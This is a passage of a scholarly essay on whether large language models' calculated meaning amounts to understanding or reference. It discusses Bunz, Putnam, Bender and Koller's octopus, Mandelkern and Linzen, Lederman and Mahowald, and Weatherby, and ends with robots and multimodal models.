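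Someone who works on catastrophic risk could reply that Aradau and Bunz's own examples are evidence against their argument. In 2018, four years after Bostrom's book, more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military project to analyse drone video automatically. In November 2021, over 140 AI researchers asked the German government to oppose autonomous weapons. These cases don't prove that fear of catastrophe leads to action, but they cast doubt on the idea that it generally prevents action. The two camps also want some of the same things. Requiring outsiders to test a system before anyone uses it would help people whom a camera might misidentify and give early warning of more dangerous abilities. Aradau and Bunz's argument is stronger where attention is limited, because a minister who spends the year on hypothetical machines has less time to deal with the cameras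 already in the street.

### AI as an interpreter

*Computational hermeneutics*, a February 2026 paper by Bunz and 37 co-authors, seems at first to contradict her 2019 title, though not every phrase in it need be hers. Kommers and colleagues call generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, a cultural technology that "does" interpretation. They use quotation marks because the systems don't interpret as humans do, and they warn against crediting them with human intentions. In *Parrots All the Way Down*, Roberge and Lebrun similarly write of "interpreting machines", which they see as a challenge to hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation.

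Hermeneutic scholars often describe interpretation as a circle. A reader understands a line of a poem in the light of the whole poem, then revises the view of the whole in the light of the line. Kommers and colleagues find the same movement in the transformer, where attention updates the vector of each word from its relations to the others. They call generative systems "context machines", and think that such machines face three challenges familiar from the humanities:

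- **Situatedness.** Meaning arises only in a context. *Huckleberry Finn* reads differently today than it did in nineteenth-century America, and a chatbot that seems to speak from nowhere in fact offers a particular point of view.
- **Plurality.** Several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities make sense of the world in different ways. What one group considers a bias may be a value to another.
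- **Ambiguity.** Interpretations conflict, and it isn't always desirable to settle the conflict. A program may need to decide whether "light" refers to brightness or weight, but a poem with only one possible reading has lost much of its interest.

The comparison with the transformer is suggestive but goes too far in places. Kommers and colleagues see plurality in the fact that a model scores several possible next words. In the textbook example, though, "all" and "the" are alternative ways to continue "So long and thanks for", while a reader who finds two meanings in one line is interpreting the same words in two ways. The program also has to pick one word before it can continue, whereas a critic can keep both readings.

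Their proposals for testing AI don't depend on the comparison. First, benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, should run over several exchanges and cover individual cases as well as averages. Benchmarks should also include people, because a person and a system produce an interpretation together, and problems such as excessive reliance appear only when someone uses the system. Finally, testers should measure the cultural context along with the output. Kommers and colleagues mention one benchmark that compares Chinese and American norms for AI-generated videos, and another that draws on more than 10,000 human annotations about cultural expectations.

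Whether the two positions agree depends on what each means by "culture". In 2019 Bunz asked whether people wrongly treat AI as something that belongs in their world. Kommers and colleagues mean that developers build these systems from cultural material and that the systems affect what people write, read and make. Both can be true, because a system can affect culture without belonging to it. Bunz kept the distinction in June 2026, when she wrote that calculated meaning "sits fundamentally differently in our world" from the language of people who communicate, even where the two look alike.

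The tension is in the tone of Kommers and colleagues, who hope to turn generative AI from a machine that gives answers into an "interpretive partner". A reader who worries about premature acceptance might think that this name encourages it, since a partner is someone already accepted. On testing, however, the paper gives the 2019 complaint the practical content it lacked. Its approach covers only tasks without a single right answer, and Kommers and colleagues accept standardized tests for the rest. Whether a face in a London street belongs to the person on the watchlist has one right answer, but the principle of including people still applies, since a test of the software alone can't show how often an officer would notice that an alert is false.

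## Whether calculating meaning amounts to understanding

An institution can test a system in all these ways without deciding whether the system understands anything. Bunz comes closest to that question in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, her 2026 essay in *Critical Inquiry*. She contrasts people, who communicate meaning by exchanging words in a world they share, with large language models, which calculate meaning from form alone (words and their arrangement), without any relation to the things the words are about. She sees a difference even where the results look alike, because things affect how people speak and write, including in fiction.

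Bunz calls this "calibrated". A cook who writes down a cake recipe and then burns the cake will change the baking time. Training also corrects a language model that learns from recipes, but it does so by comparing the model's prediction with the next word of the recipe, so a misprint counts as the right answer. On this reading, both kinds of language have a standard, but only the cook's standard takes into account how the cake turns out.

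### Things in novels

Fiction is a difficulty for this contrast, since novelists write about people who never lived. Bunz took her inspiration from a book on this problem, *Fictional Truth* (1990) by the literary theorist Michael Riffaterre. He argued that a novel seems true because of relations among words. Readers accept what follows from the text so far and from the commonplaces of their language, without needing to compare it with reality. If a narrator introduces a miser who later saves candle ends, the detail convinces because it fits the word "miser". Readers find a story true even when the novelist signals that it is invented, for instance through comically apt names.

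This seems at first to strengthen the case for machine understanding. A network trained on enough novels will assign a higher probability to "candle ends" after a mention of a miser, and by Riffaterre's standard that is a good part of what fictional truth requires. So Bunz needs to explain what things do in a story if the words for them don't have to refer to real things.

For this she turns to Bill Brown, a literary scholar known for "thing theory". Her title seems to play on his "How to Do Things with Things (A Toy Story)", which appears in *Bill Brown*, Critical Inquiry's list of his articles. In "Thing Theory" (2001), Brown distinguishes things from objects. People look through an object to whatever they use it for, and they notice it as a thing when it stops working, as when a drill breaks or a car stalls. He begins with a novel by A. S. Byatt in which a student, tired of literary theory,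 looks at a filthy window in a seminar room and decides that he must have things. Byatt invented the window, but she and her readers have sat behind dirty glass. Things can probably calibrate even fiction in this way, because writer and reader both measure the invented window by windows they know.

A model learns about windows only from descriptions of them, and the literary scholar Hannes Bajohr has some evidence on whether this shows in its stories. Bajohr trained a German-language model further on texts he chose and used it to write a novel, published in 2023. *The Latent Space of Meaning and the Novel* describes the results of such experiments as stylistically unified but with little causal depth, held together by a "weak force" of association. One might expect this from a model that has never checked its words against things. But weak causation in a story is poor evidence that a machine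 calculated it, because a larger or newer model may well keep a plot together better, and Bajohr himself compares the effect to that of certain experimental novels, which people wrote that way on purpose.

### Putnam's ant

In discussing nonfiction, Bunz draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant crawling across sand and happening to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He denies that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. Resemblance isn't enough for the line to refer to Churchill, and neither is spelling his name by chance. Reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about, requires some further connection.

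Putnam then applies the point to computers. He imagines a machine that can pass for a person in typed conversation but has no eyes, ears or hands. It can talk about apples but couldn't recognize one. Putnam concedes that the machine has a causal link to apples, since its designers have seen some, but he considers the link too weak. If all apples ceased to exist, the machine would talk about them exactly as before.

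The first transformer models were very similar to this machine. One important difference was that they learned from an enormous number of sentences written by people who had eaten apples.

### What Bunz concludes

Bunz calls generated writing "a new and different mode of production with its own and different strengths", rather than a failed copy of human writing. She adds that it has its own capabilities, concerns and "needs for care when making meaning". One such need would be for someone to bake the cake before the recipe is printed, however well it reads.

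Bunz put the argument more bluntly in an earlier announcement, where she described calculated meaning as "fundamentally unlike meaning produced in communication". In the published version she claims only that it has a different place in the world. The later wording is easier to defend because it allows that a generated sentence and a human one may mean the same thing and still differ in how they came about and what people can do with them. With it, Bunz also returns to the 2019 question of how AI fits into the world.

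The abstract in Critical Inquiry's *Spring 2026* (2026) ends with a call to study the "transactional border linking calculation to communication". People regularly cross that border when they type a question, a program calculates a continuation, and they read it as an answer. In her inaugural lecture, announced in King's College London's *Culture as Calculation*, Bunz says that the humanities, which analysed "symbolic culture" in the twentieth century, should now try to understand "vector culture".

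The philosopher Sybille Krämer (2025) makes a similar distinction, but sees ordinary written language as both expression that humans can interpret and statistics that machines can operate on. On that view, the difference lies in what people and machines do with a text, and a novel by Byatt also has both dimensions. This helps explain why the two kinds of writing can look alike, but makes it harder to say that a finished text belongs to only one of them.

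None of this settles whether a language model understands what it produces. Other writers have answered more directly, and they disagree mainly about the extent to which meaning depends on contact with things.

### The octopus

In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. In their best-known argument, they imagine two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

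The octopus manages small talk, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it can respond acceptably by praising the idea. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus has seen only the expressions, so it can't learn that relation.

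Today's models do give usable advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. Bender and Koller could answer that more text only makes truly new requests rarer. That answer preserves their principle but weakens the octopus story, which was persuasive because the octopus was bound to fail in the emergency. If a model can pass nearly any such test, the claim that it lacks meaning has to rest on how meaning is defined.

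Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They think meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts in a mind. Somebody who knows that an uncle is a parent's brother, and can work out who is whose uncle, knows most of what there is to know about the word. They argue that a model probably captures important aspects of meaning because its internal states also stand in such relations. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers could swap "small" for "hot" across three languages, fit this view well. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) adds evidence, from tasks resembling invented languages, that models use meaning to abstract, which counts against the idea that they merely stitch phrases together.

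Putnam, however, identified a gap in explaining meaning by conceptual role. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets connect "water" with the same other words and draw the same conclusions from it, yet each population is talking about the liquid on its own planet. Relations between concepts therefore don't fix what a word refers to, either for people or for models.

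### Words with a history

Putnam's solution to his own puzzle unexpectedly suggests how language models' words might refer. On Earth, "water" refers to the liquid around people because they have always used the word for it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) builds on this idea with the example of Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would have said nothing.

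Luke has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, so neither his experience nor his beliefs can connect the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the connection to the word's history, a chain of uses that runs from Luke's message back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence takes in a word with the same history, so it receives more than form, even if it can access only the form. Bunz writes that models work "bare of any relation to the outside world". That describes what a model can access, but if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, it doesn't describe the words themselves.

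They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, as Luke does and the ants don't. The model converses much as members do, which is some evidence that it belongs.

Putnam's complaint about the machine and the apples is weaker here, because Peano died in 1932 and nothing that happens to him now could change how Luke uses his name either. But Luke at least means to use the name as other people do. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that meaningful output requires the right kind of intentions, that a model can't plausibly have them, and that deferring to a community can't replace them. The paper grants that people can still acquire true beliefs from what a model writes.

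Other philosophers look for a source of meaning outside the model's mind. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, relies on chains of communication like Luke's. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model joins those chains but argues that the intentions of the model's designers can make its words refer. Grindrod holds that a model's outputs can be meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists, even if the model has no thoughts about anything.

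That last possibility shows that something can produce meaningful text without understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the example of a page that falls into a broken photocopier. The copy refers to Shakespeare because the biographer who wrote the page did, but nobody thinks the photocopier understands the biography. They call such meaning derivative, unlike the basic meaning of words produced by a being with beliefs, desires and intentions.

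Even new sentences can have derivative meaning. A program might replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random and produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but its words and grammar come from people. Lederman and Mahowald think a language model does something like this on a much larger scale, taking words from its data and combining them in ways that depend on what makes human sentences intelligible.

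Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald had ChatGPT pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the data. One might reply that the name gets its reference from the descriptions around it, which people had already used for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald therefore add a case in which a model uses keyboard characters to draw a new picture, one that nobody can have written about before, and names its parts.

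They consider whether the reference could come from the people who gave feedback in training, the company that built the model, the user or the reader. The reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can also find a sentence in marks left by the wind. It would be simpler to suppose that the model means something by the name. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Coined names are then some evidence that models have such states for anyone who gives the theory some credence, but not for those who reject it. This is the only one of these arguments about reference in which the words are evidence of a mind behind them.

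### Language without the ladder

The media theorist Leif Weatherby thinks the search for reference starts in the wrong place. In *Language Machines* (2025), he rejects the idea that words first attach to things and the rest of language builds on that, which *the third Yes*, an essay on the book, discusses as the "ladder of reference". He goes back to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a word's value depends on its differences from other words. French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English has "sheep" and "mutton", so "sheep" doesn't have quite the same value as *mouton*, even when an English speaker and a French speaker point at the same animal.

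Weatherby's best argument is the success of the models. If a program that has only relations between words can produce fluent language, then much of language must consist of such relations. In an interview with Robin Manley, he says that critics of AI too often respond that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". He calls this remainder humanism, because it defines the human as whatever machines haven't yet managed, and he counts Bender's appeal to the speaker's intent as an example. *Does Writing have a Future?* similarly criticizes the complaint that a model has never seen or felt a chair as part of logocentrism, an old tradition that treats words as secondary to a reality outside them.

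Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who works with computers, reaches a similar view from the history of AI. In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, he points out that researchers had long thought of intelligence as an attribute of individual minds, while language models imitate large bodies of writing and are in this sense models of culture. Whether a model understands "chair" as a person does then matters less than what it has learned from the many ways people write about chairs.

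But much of what people want from language depends on reference. A patient who asks how many tablets to take needs an answer about those tablets, and an answer can relate correctly to other words and still be dangerous. Reference also helps explain the patterns that Weatherby starts from. "Apricot" occurs near "jam" partly because people make jam from apricots. A model can use this pattern without access to the fruit, though the pattern would not exist if the fruit didn't.

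*Computation and its Connotations*, another essay on the book, also finds a tension within the theory. Meaning can be a fixed set of relations between the words of a complete message, or the tendency of an incomplete message towards its completion. The first corresponds to the vector and the second to the likely next word, and a theory of meaning has to explain how one becomes the other.

Like Weatherby, Bunz refuses to treat generated language as a defective version of human language. Both contributed to *Thinking with AI* (Bajohr 2025), a collection that uses machine learning to rethink questions in the humanities. Unlike Weatherby, she gives things a role in her account of human language. This lets her explain the danger of the tablets, but she must also show that human language depends on things in the way she supposes, even in the long stretches where people, like Luke, only repeat what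 they have read.

### Models that see and act

The early models that Bunz writes about learned from text, but many later ones also take in images, and some can act. Suppose engineers let one of the models that can act control a robot that has to pick up boxes.

A model that controls a robot can't succeed through plausible sentences alone, because the robot's hand will miss a box if the model misjudges where the box is. Putnam's machine would have talked about apples whether or not there were any, but a model with a working camera can stop reporting an apple on the table once someone has eaten it. Bender and Koller's argument also concerned only learning from form, and they allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that included more than form.

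If the robot is only simulated, its boxes are also products of calculation. Even with a real robot, a model may use feedback without learning from it. A cook who burns a cake writes a better recipe the next day, but a model may correct the robot's arm during a task and still write about arms and boxes as it did before, unless engineers train it on the results. If they do, physical things begin to calibrate its language, and Bunz's contrast becomes a matter of degree.

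Giving a model cameras and robot arms would make less difference to its grasp of a name like "Peano" or a word like "incompleteness", because people also learn these mostly from other people's sentences. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't require a model to see anything, and Lederman and Mahowald think that much of their argument also applies to models that handle images.

If "form alone" no longer describes the newest models, the difference between calculation and communication must depend more on the people involved. A friend who recommends a restaurant will get complaints if the food was bad, and may have to apologize. Training on human ratings gives a model something comparable, although the raters usually judge the recommendation without having eaten there. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training is how a model's words come to refer to things, because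 the raters hold it to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without such training write text with an equal claim to be meaningful.
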